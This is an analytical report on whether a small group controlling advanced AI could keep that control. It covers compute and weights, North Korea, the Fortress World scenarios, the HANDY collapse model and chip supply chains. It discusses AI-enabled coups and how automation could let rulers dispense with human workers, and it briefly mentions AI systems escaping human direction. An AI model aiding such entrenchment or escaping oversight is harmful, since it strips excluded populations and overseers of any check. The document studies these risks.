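# Whether control of advanced AI by a small group would last or collapse

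## What concentrated control, stability and collapse mean

Control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is concentrated when a small set of people, firms or officials decides who may use the most capable AI systems, and for what. Those who decide are the controlling group, and those who are denied access and have no say in the decision are the excluded population. In 2026 a few American companies own most of the world's AI hardware, a handful of developers build the leading models, and the United States government has begun to rule on who may use them. Whether such control could last for decades or centuries depends on facts about chips, armies and politics. The answer also depends on the definitions of "control", "stable" and "collapse", which people use to mean quite different things.

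### Compute, weights and general intelligence

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Specialised chips in data centres supply it. Developers often measure the size of a training run in floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model, even without the consent of the firm that paid for the training. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out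 that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close one it has already opened.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability that anyone has reached. Because the frontier moves, a group that wants to stay ahead has to keep renewing its advantage, by advancing faster or by exclusion, which means keeping others from obtaining comparable compute, models or knowledge. The capability lag is the time outsiders take to match what the leader could do at a given date.

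Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ on whether it must be able to do physical work. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines it as AI that can do all relevant tasks, including robotic labour, at least as well and as cheaply as any human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as AI that outperforms 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A ruler whose AI could only do desk work would still need human soldiers, electricians and police, any of whom might refuse an order. This report uses the first, stricter definition because a ruler with AI that met it might not need those people.

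### Four degrees of concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. By this definition, a company can have a large market share but little power.

The mildest degree of concentration is a market with few suppliers. Customers pay what the suppliers ask, but they can switch, and one supplier cannot shut a customer out while its competitors want the business. Such a market exists now. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the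 rest from cloud companies.

Restricting access to certain capabilities is a further step, and some developers already take it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for cybersecurity and biology research that only vetted organisations may use. The public gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI has released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers.

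A government can decide within days who may use a private company's AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that later that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary.

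Dominance by one state would mean that one government could get its way on AI even if all the others resisted. In late 2026, the United States perhaps half meets this definition. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. But a lead in hardware doesn't give Washington control over China, which makes its own AI chips, trains its own models and has nuclear weapons. Washington can slow China down but can't dictate to it.

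No small group has exclusive control of advanced AI. In Anthropic's own comparison, its Fable 5.2 model scores 69.9% on a software engineering test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. Google's model scores highest on a test of business workflows. The comparison is weak evidence that Anthropic leads, but better evidence that its rivals are close, since Anthropic had no reason to overstate their scores.

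The table, however, covers only released models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale. The same sources described a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did that, outsiders would lose access to the models and could no longer measure how far behind they were. Even then, at least two companies would hold such models, and neither could exclude the other.

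The move from there to exclusive control could be gradual, or it could come through an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using advanced AI in place of human supporters. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases in which AI lets a few actors severely disempower most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. This definition suits their aim of identifying the worst risks, but it includes permanence. Asking whether concentrated control would last requires a definition that leaves permanence open.

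### What makes an arrangement stable

Game theorists call an arrangement an equilibrium when no party can do better by changing its own conduct while the others keep to theirs. A stable equilibrium also recovers from moderate shocks. For example, suppose a ruler has a hundred guards, each of whom gains by deserting only if at least thirty others desert. If ten guards leave after a bad winter, the other ninety still do best by staying, and the ruler hires ten more. If the threshold were five instead of thirty, the arrangement would still be an equilibrium with every guard at his post, and it would look the same from outside, but the same ten desertions would give the remaining guards reason to desert too.

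Long duration does not prove that an arrangement is stable, though people often treat the two as the same. An arrangement can last because nobody has yet tested it or because an outsider supports it, and a stable one can end early if the shock is large enough. Finnveden and colleagues define stability as a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This definition is a forecast and doesn't specify what would make an arrangement last. They add that an institution can be stable against some things and not others, which is a more useful way to describe stability.

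A stable equilibrium has to withstand shocks, and it also has to leave no one who could overturn it with a reason to do so. A government with large reserves may survive sanctions and bad harvests for years while its own generals realize they would gain by removing it.

Lock-in is different again. Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and a much smaller set of likely outcomes after. Human extinction counts, although it leaves no parties to be in equilibrium. The absence of a common ruler would also lock in if many groups of settlers left for space in different directions and global coordination then became permanently impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord instead defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition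 because it requires saying who is supposed to be able to make the change, which is hard for an AI system whose builders made it averse to changing. On either definition, a group that ruled for only five years could cause lock-in by fixing something permanent before it fell.

### North Korea as a test case

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the state's founding in 1948, through two successions from father to son. Jones, in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China*, puts South Korea's income per head at 28 times the North's and its life expectancy at ten years longer. Neither poverty nor sanctions have ended the regime. The Korea Times (2026) reported that output has passed its 2017 level, when the United Nations imposed its toughest sanctions, and that the Bank of Korea, the South's central bank, estimates growth of 3.1%, 3.7% and 3.5% for 2023, 2024 and 2025. These figures are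 uncertain because North Korea has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s and the Bank of Korea values Northern output at Southern prices.

So the regime has lasted and is fairly resistant to shocks, but much of that resistance comes from foreign support. China accounted for 98% of the North's official trade in 2024 by Jones's figure, while *How China keeps North Korea's economy alive* (DW, 2026) puts its share of legitimate trade at 95%. Russia supplies food, oil and weapons technology in return for arms and troops. If this is an equilibrium, it depends on China and Russia continuing to see more gain in keeping the regime than in dropping it. That falls well short of lock-in, because a change of policy in either country could put the regime's survival in doubt.

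North Korea's regime survived the loss of its Soviet patron around 1991, though a famine followed that killed hundreds of thousands of people, so nobody knows whether it would fall without China. The case does show that a group can keep control of a ruined economy for generations, and that how long it lasts may depend on other people's decisions. An AI developer that rents its data centres also depends on others, though less severely.

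### Two meanings of collapse

When people predict that concentrated control would collapse, some mean that the group would lose control and others that society would break down.

Loss of control by the group means that it loses its exclusive position, while society may go on functioning. Suppose an employee copies the weights of the best model and posts them online. The group's hold on that model ends within hours, nobody can recall the copies, and the next morning the trains run as usual. (Writers on AI safety mostly use "loss of control" for something else, the case in which AI systems escape human direction. That would end the group's position as well, along with everybody else's.)

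Societal collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of population, production and political order. Past rulers could seldom keep power through a collapse, because they depended on their society's taxes, labour and soldiers. North Korea's ruling family survived a famine that caused terrible losses of population and production, but political order also held, so it was not a full collapse. Automation could make a ruler's survival depend much less on society's. Stead and Hobbs use the term "human redundancy" for the mechanism by which people lose their leverage once a ruler no longer needs their work, military service or cooperation in government. A group whose machines ran its own power stations and data centres could in principle keep exclusive control of AI even if the rest of the country had collapsed.

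Control can also end by agreement, without either kind of collapse. South Africa's white minority government negotiated its way out of power between 1990 and 1994. The usual obstacle is a commitment problem, in which those who hand over power have to trust promises that their successors could later break. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that AI might ease this problem, because parties who disagree could jointly build AI systems that enforce their compromise. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to accelerate research dramatically. This seems right, because a party has much more reason to insure itself against losing before it knows whether it will come first than after it has won.

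### The arithmetic of lasting

A hazard rate is the probability that an arrangement ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. If the rate is a constant $h$, the chance of surviving $t$ years is

$$S(t) = (1-h)^t,$$

and half of all such arrangements have ended after $\ln 2 / (-\ln(1-h))$ years, the half-life.

| Hazard rate per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
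|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% | practically nil |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.07% | about 1,000 years | 93% | about 50% |

A regime with a 5% chance of ending each year has an even chance of ending within 13.5 years. About two in a hundred such regimes would still reach North Korea's 78 years by luck alone, which is another reason not to infer that a regime is stable because it has lasted a long time.

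The rate is a total over all the ways an arrangement can end. Suppose there are five independent causes, say revolt, a split at the top, foreign attack, a ruinous mistake and a failed succession, each with a probability of 1% a year. Together they give $1 - 0.99^5$, or 4.9% a year, and a half-life of about 14 years. Removing one of the five raises the half-life to a little over 17 years. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that indicated a similar gain in a real case, with the average dictator staying in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Removing four of the five still gives a half-life of only 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, each of the five has to fall to about 0.014% a year, or one failure in some 7,200 years.

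This result depends heavily on two assumptions, that the causes are independent and that the rate is constant. If the causes tend to occur in the same years, the total is lower than 4.9%, though never lower than the rate for the largest single cause. The assumption of a constant rate matters more. If the rate starts at 5% and halves every ten years, about 36% of such arrangements never end. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution need not be perfectly stable from the start, because it could first secure a few decades and use them to secure a few centuries. Those who expect permanent rule and those who expect it to fail disagree about whether anything could keep lowering the rate like that for every cause.

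Long rule therefore requires a group to suppress every cause of failure at once, since the one it neglects sets the limit. For control of AI, that comes to six conditions:

- keeping outsiders from obtaining comparable compute, models or knowledge;
- containing the excluded population;
- holding the group itself together;
- surviving attack and resistance by rival states;
- avoiding mistakes large enough to ruin what the group controls;
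- passing power on when leaders die or leave.

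## Fortress World and other accounts of rule by a protected elite

A detailed account of rule by a protected elite came out of environmental research in the 1990s. The Stockholm Environment Institute convened the Global Scenario Group in 1995 to study whether world development could continue without exhausting the planet or leaving billions of people in poverty. The group's *Branch Points* (Gallopin, Hammond and colleagues, 1997) describes six possible futures. Present institutions survive in two of them, and new values produce a fairer and greener society in another two. The last two, grouped as Barbarization, are Breakdown, in which political order disintegrates, and Fortress World, in which elites keep order by force.

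### How the fortress comes about

Breakdown and Fortress World begin with the same crisis. After the Cold War, market economies spread everywhere and rich countries lose interest in helping poor ones. Television and tourism show people in poor countries a way of life that they slowly realise they will never have. Many of them are young, and the educated ones who are losing status are especially angry. They migrate in large numbers. Meanwhile, fisheries collapse, depriving a billion people of their main source of protein, and countries that share rivers come into conflict over water. Rich countries start to see the poor as a source of crime, disease and terrorism, and they spend more on security. That leaves less money for infrastructure and the environment, and as both deteriorate, the poor become more desperate.

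In this story, scientific and technical knowledge increasingly becomes a private commodity. Rich countries and multinational companies control innovation and keep most of the economic benefit, though they sell high-tech products worldwide. Gallopin and colleagues add that private ownership slows progress on fundamental problems, presumably because fewer people can build on each discovery. Eventually technology stagnates in every field except security for the privileged.

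As order breaks down, the institutions that still have power have to react. These include alliances of countries, multinational companies and armed forces. If the rich and the companies compete with one another, the result is Breakdown, and if they unite to control the poor, it is Fortress World.

This is a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each may gain more by leaving the effort to others. Every surviving power would be safer in a common front than in a general collapse, but each might prefer to seize an oil field while the others paid for the police. Gallopin and colleagues say that in Fortress World the powerful understand the danger and manage to organise. They don't explain why, although whether the powerful organise determines which of the two futures occurs.

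In Breakdown, the security forces of the remaining rich areas cannot contain the violence. Refugees carry disorder into neighbouring regions, trade shrinks, and industrial economies that depend on imports fall into depression. Many regions return to something like feudal or tribal rule. Population falls, partly because couples see no future for children. Inequality also falls, but only because everyone becomes poorer. The authors think this full societal collapse could last for many decades.

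In Fortress World, the elites withdraw into protected enclaves, mostly in historically rich countries but with some in poor ones. They put strategic minerals, fresh water and important biological resources under military control, and use repression to keep oil fields and mines for themselves. The majority live outside in poverty, without basic rights or freedom to move. Technology survives inside the enclaves, with some innovation, but decays elsewhere. The elites keep their surroundings clean partly by exporting pollution, and turn favoured landscapes into reserves that the poor may not enter.

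### How long the authors thought it would last

Gallopin and colleagues argue that Fortress World's survival depends on whether the enclaves stay organised enough to control everyone else. A general uprising could overturn the system, especially if rivalry had already divided the rich. They write that it appears to carry "the seeds of its own destruction", but that it might survive for decades first. Its fall could lead to Breakdown, in which society collapses along with the elite, or to a new and fairer world order, in which the elite loses control but society goes on.

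The claim about self-destruction is weaker than it sounds, because the account identifies what could end the system but doesn't argue that an uprising or a split has to happen. It could have argued that fear of general collapse unites the enclaves, so that successful repression would gradually remove their reason to cooperate. But the excluded majority would still be dangerous, which would give the enclaves a reason to keep cooperating. "Decades" is also a long time, as the Kim family's rule in North Korea shows.

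*Great Transition* (Raskin, Banuri and colleagues, 2002) retold the Fortress World story after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Terrorism and environmental damage grow until military, corporate and governmental bodies form an "Alliance for Global Salvation". The alliance uses a remodelled United Nations to declare a planetary state of emergency, and sends forces to crush disorder in one region after another. The winners then write the division between included and excluded people into law, and control those outside with high-tech surveillance and ordinary brutality. This version adds some details that *Branch Points* left out, giving the alliance a name, a legal platform and an emergency to justify it. Its verdict on stability is almost the same. In *Branch Points* the scenario seemed to contain the seeds of its own destruction, and in *Great Transition* it "may contain" them. *Great Transition*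 gives no reason for the change, but the more cautious wording fits its argument better.

Several of them looked back twenty years later. In *Which Future Are We Living In?*, Raskin (2022) judged that market-led development still dominated but that Barbarization had gained ground. He thought Breakdown would become more likely if authoritarian leaders came to power and could not build a coordinated global police state. In the same forum, Tariq Banuri wrote that surveillance systems already keep people out far more effectively than physical barriers. Al Hammond found it hard to imagine a policy that would make companies submit their AI software to independent assessment of its possible harms.

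Other contributors doubted that fortresses could work at all. The political theorist Diana Coole called insulated enclaves unfeasible because floods, wildfires and droughts would reach the rich as well. Alexander Lautensach, who works on human ecology, expected a patchwork of small fortresses, each living off whatever surrounding land it could hold. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, thought the United States had started to manage a Fortress World after the Soviet collapse, with hundreds of military bases and the ability to intervene almost anywhere. He notes that Russia and China reject that arrangement. If he is right, the rich have never formed the common front described in the original scenario, and the nearest thing to it is one very strong enclave facing two others with nuclear weapons.

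### What a scenario can show

A scenario is a story about how the future could unfold, in which each event helps explain the next. It can show that an outcome is coherent, meaning that the world could get there from the present without anyone acting inexplicably or any physical law being broken. It can also show where paths to different outcomes diverge. Fortress World does this well when it traces the difference between repression and chaos to whether the powerful cooperate.

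The Fortress World scenario cannot show how likely its outcome is. Raskin and colleagues say nobody can predict the global future because information about the present is incomplete, complex systems can change abruptly when they cross a threshold, and much depends on choices people have not yet made. Gallopin and colleagues say nobody can rigorously assign probabilities to changes of this kind.

Detailed scenarios tend to mislead readers about how likely they are. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture and so more believable, but it can only make the scenario less probable. Suppose the path to Fortress World has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before. The whole path then has only about a 17% chance, even though each step is more likely than not.

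One early step in the story, a rise in absolute poverty, has not happened as described. Gilberto Gallopín himself noted in the 2022 forum that absolute poverty had fallen significantly for most of the period. Elites could still reach Fortress World by another route, and it is hard to say what would rule the scenario out. Raskin described the world of 2002 as a mixture of all six scenarios, and the world of 2022 as a mixture in different proportions. On that reading, almost any event counts as a sign of one scenario or another. The scenarios help in working out what a fortress would need, but they provide almost no evidence that one is coming or that it would fall.

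### A mathematical test: the HANDY model

A mathematical model can test whether a society of elites and workers would destroy itself under stated assumptions. *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) adapts the equations biologists use for predators and prey, with people as the predators and natural resources as the prey. It adds a store of wealth and divides people into commoners, who do all the productive work, and elites, who manage the work and pay themselves more.

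The model consists of four equations, in which a dot means the rate of change per year:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot{x}_C &= \beta_C x_C - \alpha_C x_C \\
\dot{x}_E &= \beta_E x_E - \alpha_E x_E \\
\dot{y} &= \gamma y(\lambda - y) - \delta x_C y \\
\dot{w} &= \delta x_C y - C_C - C_E
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two equations describe how the number of Commoners $x_C$ and the number of Elites $x_E$ each grow with births, at rate $\beta$, and shrink with deaths, at rate $\alpha$. In the third, Nature $y$ regrows towards a maximum $\lambda$, at a speed that depends on $\gamma$, and Commoners deplete it, with the depletion factor $\delta$ setting how much each Commoner extracts. In the fourth, the stock of Wealth $w$ grows by what the Commoners extract and shrinks by what the two classes consume.

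Consumption links the equations together. While Wealth is plentiful, each Commoner receives a subsistence wage $s$ and each Elite receives $\kappa s$, where $\kappa$ is the inequality factor. When Wealth falls below a threshold $w_{th}$, both are cut in proportion:

$$C_C = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{w_{th}}\right) s x_C, \qquad C_E = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{w_{th}}\right) \kappa s x_E.$$

The threshold equals ten years of full pay for everyone. A person who receives at least $s$ has a 1% chance of dying each year, and this rises to 7% for someone who receives nothing. Commoners, whose full pay is $s$, start to starve as soon as pay is cut. If $\kappa$ is 100, the Elites' death rate doesn't rise until Wealth has fallen to a hundredth of the threshold.

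Motesharrei and colleagues ran the model for different societies and depletion factors. They write $\delta^*$ for the factor that supports the largest steady population in a society without Elites. With their typical values, that population is 75,000.

| Society | Depletion factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No Elites | $\delta^*$ | Population rises smoothly to the maximum and stays there |
| No Elites | 2.5 times $\delta^*$ | Population overshoots, oscillates and settles at a lower level |
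| No Elites | 4 times $\delta^*$ | Repeated booms and collapses |
| No Elites | 5.5 times $\delta^*$ | Full collapse without recovery |
| Elites paid 100 times as much | $\delta^*$ | Apparent stability for centuries, then Commoners die out and Elites follow |
| Elites paid 100 times as much | 15 times $\delta^*$ | Fast, full collapse |
| Elites paid 10 times as much, with adjusted birth rates | Best value for that society | Steady population |

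The runs also include a society where some people do not work but everyone receives the same pay. With one non-worker for every four workers, it behaves much like the society without Elites and collapses if depletion is too high. Raising the ratio to six non-workers for every worker prevents that collapse, because fewer people are depleting Nature. So in this model, a large share of non-workers doesn't by itself make a society collapse.

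In the model, a society can collapse in two ways. In a Type-N collapse, people exhaust Nature, Wealth runs out, and then the population falls. This can happen with or without Elites. In a Type-L collapse, labour runs out instead. The Elites consume so much that the Commoners starve, production stops for lack of workers, and finally the Elites starve too. Nature meanwhile recovers to its maximum.

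A Type-L collapse looks like proof that a fortress must destroy itself. For about 500 years, the model run with highly paid Elites and moderate depletion looks almost the same as the run without Elites. "Human and Nature Dynamics" suggests that such a long calm would help Elites dismiss warnings, because they could point out that everything had gone well so far.

### Why the model's elite destroys itself

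The Type-L collapse results from uninterrupted growth in the number of Elites, which no elite could sustain indefinitely. In that run the Elites begin as a thousandth of one person. Because they are never hungry, they have a birth rate of 3% and a death rate of 1%, so their number grows by 2% a year. After 500 years there are about 20 of them, consuming as much as 2,000 Commoners. After some 680 years at that rate, they would consume as much as the 75,000 people whom Nature can support.

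Suppose instead that the Elites had just enough children to keep their number at 100, and were still paid 100 times as much as Commoners. The same equations would then have a stable equilibrium with about 63,000 Commoners. The society would recover from moderate shocks, but it would collapse if a plague left fewer than roughly 12,000 Commoners, because there would be too few workers to feed everyone. Inequality is therefore dangerous in HANDY mainly because it protects a growing elite from the hunger that would otherwise stop its growth.

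Later work supports a similar conclusion. Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, looked for conditions under which they could prove that both Elites and Commoners die out. They also let some Elites become Commoners, which sometimes averts the collapse, according to the review of later research in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026). This makes sense because it limits the number of Elites and adds workers.

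In the unequal society that Motesharrei and colleagues did find to be steady, Commoners have a birth rate of 6.5% and Elites one of 2%. At equilibrium each Commoner receives a twelfth of the subsistence wage, and Commoners die at 6.5% a year, which implies an average life of about 15 years. Even the Elites are slightly underfed. There are also 65 Elites for every 100 Commoners, so this case poorly represents rule by a small group. But it shows that a society can be sustainable in the model's sense while most of its people starve, as they more or less do outside the walls of Fortress World.

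HANDY also leaves out revolt and division within the elite, which *Branch Points* considered most dangerous to the fortress. It counts riots, rebellions and wars only as part of the death rate, along with disease and emigration. Commoners can die in the model but can't overthrow anyone, and the Elites never split. The inequality factor, which represents the balance of power between the classes, stays constant during each run. Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledge this limit and hoped to remove it in later versions. The model can therefore show whether an elite would starve itself by taking too much, but not whether revolt or rivalry would bring it down.

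### How far to trust the numbers

Motesharrei and colleagues present HANDY as a tool for thought experiments and do not claim to describe any actual society. But they also write that their unequal runs come closest to today's world. The model can't support that claim, because its typical values are round numbers that they did not estimate from data. *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model* (2019) repeated the main runs with the same values, which can only check the calculation.

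Some of the model's values are implausible. When Nature is badly depleted, the typical values make it more than double every year. Grass might regrow that fast, but forests and soils can't. The model also treats oil and minerals, which don't regrow at all, as part of the same stock. Motesharrei and colleagues assume that gains from better technology and losses from the greater consumption it encourages cancel out. They defend this with examples, such as people driving further in more efficient cars, which show that the two effects can offset each other but not that they always do. The Type-L run also depends on the assumption that Elites and Commoners have the same birth rate, which fits modern societies badly because richer people today generally have fewer children.

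The full, permanent collapse that the paper reports for the society without Elites is partly a product of the calculation. In the equations, Nature can shrink towards zero but never reach it, so it would always grow back once enough people had died, which would produce extreme cycles. The simulation moves in steps of one year and stores numbers with limited precision, and Nature ends up at exactly zero. That may be the more realistic result, because a real forest can't regrow from a tiny fraction of a tree.

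Badoual and colleagues changed several of these assumptions. They gave non-renewable resources an equation of their own, and capped how much one person can extract however abundant Nature is. Their society has a single class. A steady population is possible in it if

$$B_* < h < B_* + C,$$

where $h$ is the rate of extraction, $B_*$ is what each person consumes when births equal deaths, and $C$ is Nature's capacity. People have to extract more than they need to live, but not so much more that Nature cannot keep up. The authors found that permanent environmental damage always leads to collapse, while damage that can heal, even after a delay, may allow long-term survival. Collapse through exhaustion therefore survives a change in the equations, although it needn't involve an elite.

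Resistance to shocks is less well established. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations* (2024) added random disasters to HANDY, which it treats as a model of pre-industrial societies. Badoual and colleagues call the finding fairly reassuring, because small shocks don't radically change where the society ends up. But that test used the version without Elites, and this section is about whether an unequal society is stable.

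### What history adds

Motesharrei and colleagues compare the collapse of the Maya, whose population did not recover even though the land did, to their Type-L collapse, and that of Easter Island to their irreversible Type-N collapse. The Easter Island comparison no longer stands, since Badoual and colleagues report that recent research has disproved the supposed massive fall in the island's population in the 1600s. The Maya comparison shows only a resemblance, because researchers can adjust a model's values to fit many histories without identifying the cause of any.

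Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge who studies societal collapse, works from the historical record instead. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025) he calls large societies built on domination "Goliaths". He argues that these arose where rulers could seize a storable resource such as grain, monopolise weapons, and govern people who had nowhere else to go. In his account, as the elite took more, corruption and infighting grew and ordinary people became poorer, until a war, a disease or a change in climate brought down a state that might once have survived it. Kemp also argues that collapse often left ordinary people better off, citing skeletons that suggest people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. He expects a modern collapse to be far worse, because of nuclear weapons and because few people could now feed themselves without the wider economy.

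His account supports one claim in *Branch Points*, that inequality and elite rivalry weaken a society long before anything visible happens. But the inference from past collapses has gaps. Nearly all large states of the past were unequal, so finding inequality in those that fell is weak evidence that it caused their fall, unless the more equal ones lasted longer. The evidence from skeletons is also ambiguous, because survivors of a disaster have more land each and may eat better for that reason, whatever happened to their rulers. Every ruler in the record also depended on human farmers and soldiers, so these collapses may be a poor guide to what would happen to rulers who could use AI instead.

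### Which assumptions carry over to AI

Neither *Branch Points* nor HANDY deals with control of advanced AI, so applying them to it is inference. The inference matters most where they assume that the elite needs workers. HANDY makes this assumption explicitly. *Branch Points* says little about who does the work in Fortress World, but the scenario still requires somebody to run the mines and guard the gates.

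The effect of AI on the Type-L collapse is easy to see if machines do the work of $m$ Commoners. The equation for Wealth becomes

$$\dot{w} = \delta (x_C + m) y - C_C - C_E,$$

and machines deplete Nature as workers do. With the model's typical values and a depletion factor of $\delta^*$, machines equal to 10,000 Commoners could keep about 120 Elites at full pay indefinitely, even after every Commoner had died. In the original model, an elite that starves its workers eventually starves as well. Automation removes that link, so the elite could treat the excluded population as badly as it liked without losing its own supplies. This assumes that the machines can also maintain and replace themselves, as AGI in the strict sense could and present systems can't. Until then, HANDY's warning about labour still applies to a controlling group, in a weaker form.

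The assumption about scarce natural resources carries over less well to AI. Compute is manufactured, so its owners can build more, and using a chip doesn't reduce the number that factories can make. Data centres do need electricity, water and minerals, so a group that kept expanding them could run short. But it would have many years to notice and could switch to other energy sources, which HANDY's Elites can't do. Outsiders would face scarcity mostly because someone chose to withhold chips or models, and whoever did so would have to keep enforcing that choice.

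Neither account involves a resource that can be copied, as an AI model can. Stolen oil is lost to the group, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and ends the group's exclusive hold on that model if he has enough compute to run it. Exclusive control of AI is therefore harder to protect than control of an oil field. Copying also makes the group more productive, because it can run as many copies as its chips allow, and each copy can do work that once required another person.

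*Branch Points* has aged best in its picture of knowledge as a private commodity. Developers sell access to their models around the world while keeping the most valuable knowledge to themselves, much as the companies in the story do with their products. Contrary to the story's prediction of stagnation, AI has advanced quickly under private ownership, perhaps because several companies are competing and some developers publish their weights. The scenario can't establish whether progress would slow under a single owner.

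Kemp's three conditions also have rough counterparts in AI. Chips are a resource that a government can seize or tax, AI could become a weapon that few possess, and people would have nowhere else to go if every major economy depended on the same few systems. Only the first is clearly true in 2026. The other two depend on whether rivals can build comparable models and whether the group's members keep acting together. Gallopin and colleagues' requirement that the enclaves stay organised applies to AI with little change. AI could help the owners watch the excluded and do without their labour, but two owners with comparable systems could still use them against each other.

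## How AI chips and models can be withheld from others

A group that wanted to keep advanced AI to itself could withhold the chips, the models or both. Chips are easier to withhold because very few companies have the machines and factories needed to make them. In 2026, nobody can make a leading AI chip without a machine from the Netherlands, and most of these chips are made in Taiwan and use memory from South Korea.

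### Who controls each step

Chipmaking depends on lithography, which uses light and a patterned mask to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. An older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), focuses its light through a layer of water. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, put ASML's share of immersion machines at 98.7%. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with immersion machines by exposing each layer several times, but this takes longer and wastes more wafers.

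ASML in turn buys from 5,100 suppliers, some of which have no substitute. Zeiss, in Germany, is the only company that makes some of the mirrors ASML uses. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, if one of these mirrors were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car.

Estimates of how long China needs to replace these machines differ by a decade. TrendForce (2025) relayed a Reuters report that a Chinese prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. In October 2026 a Chinese startup showed a light source that it promised to commercialise within three to five years. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable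 machine within ten years. Low and colleagues expect large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s for EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV.

Much of the disagreement about when China will succeed in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is about whether success means a working prototype or commercial chip production. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers only began commercial production with them in 2019. If China took the same 13 years from the prototype it finished in early 2025, it would reach commercial production in 2038. It could be faster, because it knows which approach worked and has reportedly recruited former ASML engineers, or slower, because it also has to replace Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines. Either way, this barrier may hold for about a decade, which is very short for a group that hopes to rule for centuries.

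The later steps are also concentrated. The shares below come from ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) for fabrication, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* for design, and The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) for memory.

| Step | Measure | Leader | Second | Largest Chinese firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
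| Contract fabrication, all chips | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC (Taiwan), 72.5% | Samsung (South Korea), 5.9% | SMIC, 5.4% |
| Design of AI chips | Computing power shipped, fourth quarter of 2025 | Nvidia (US), 65.5% | Google (US), 22% | Huawei, 3% |
| Working memory (DRAM), all kinds | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Samsung, 38% | SK hynix (South Korea), 29% | CXMT, 9% |

TSMC's share of global foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Chang and Huang (2026), in *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*. Its position is stronger than that share suggests, because the figure includes simple chips that many firms can make. China's best factories make chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC began producing in 2018. TSMC has since moved on to 2 nanometres. China can't effectively go below 7 nanometres without EUV machines,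 so replacing TSMC would take at least as long as replacing ASML.

Chip design is easier to enter than chip manufacturing. Google, Amazon and Huawei have all designed AI chips within a few years, though each still needs another company to make them.

Memory may be the first barrier to weaken. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that pass data very quickly. SK hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron dominate the market for it. The Chinese firm CXMT mostly sells ordinary memory, but Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) describes a planned second factory in Beijing that should bring CXMT to about 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's output. An analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint said the question was when CXMT would join the three leaders, though Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to slip for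 now as the Korean firms start supplying a new generation of high-bandwidth memory.

### Data centres and electricity

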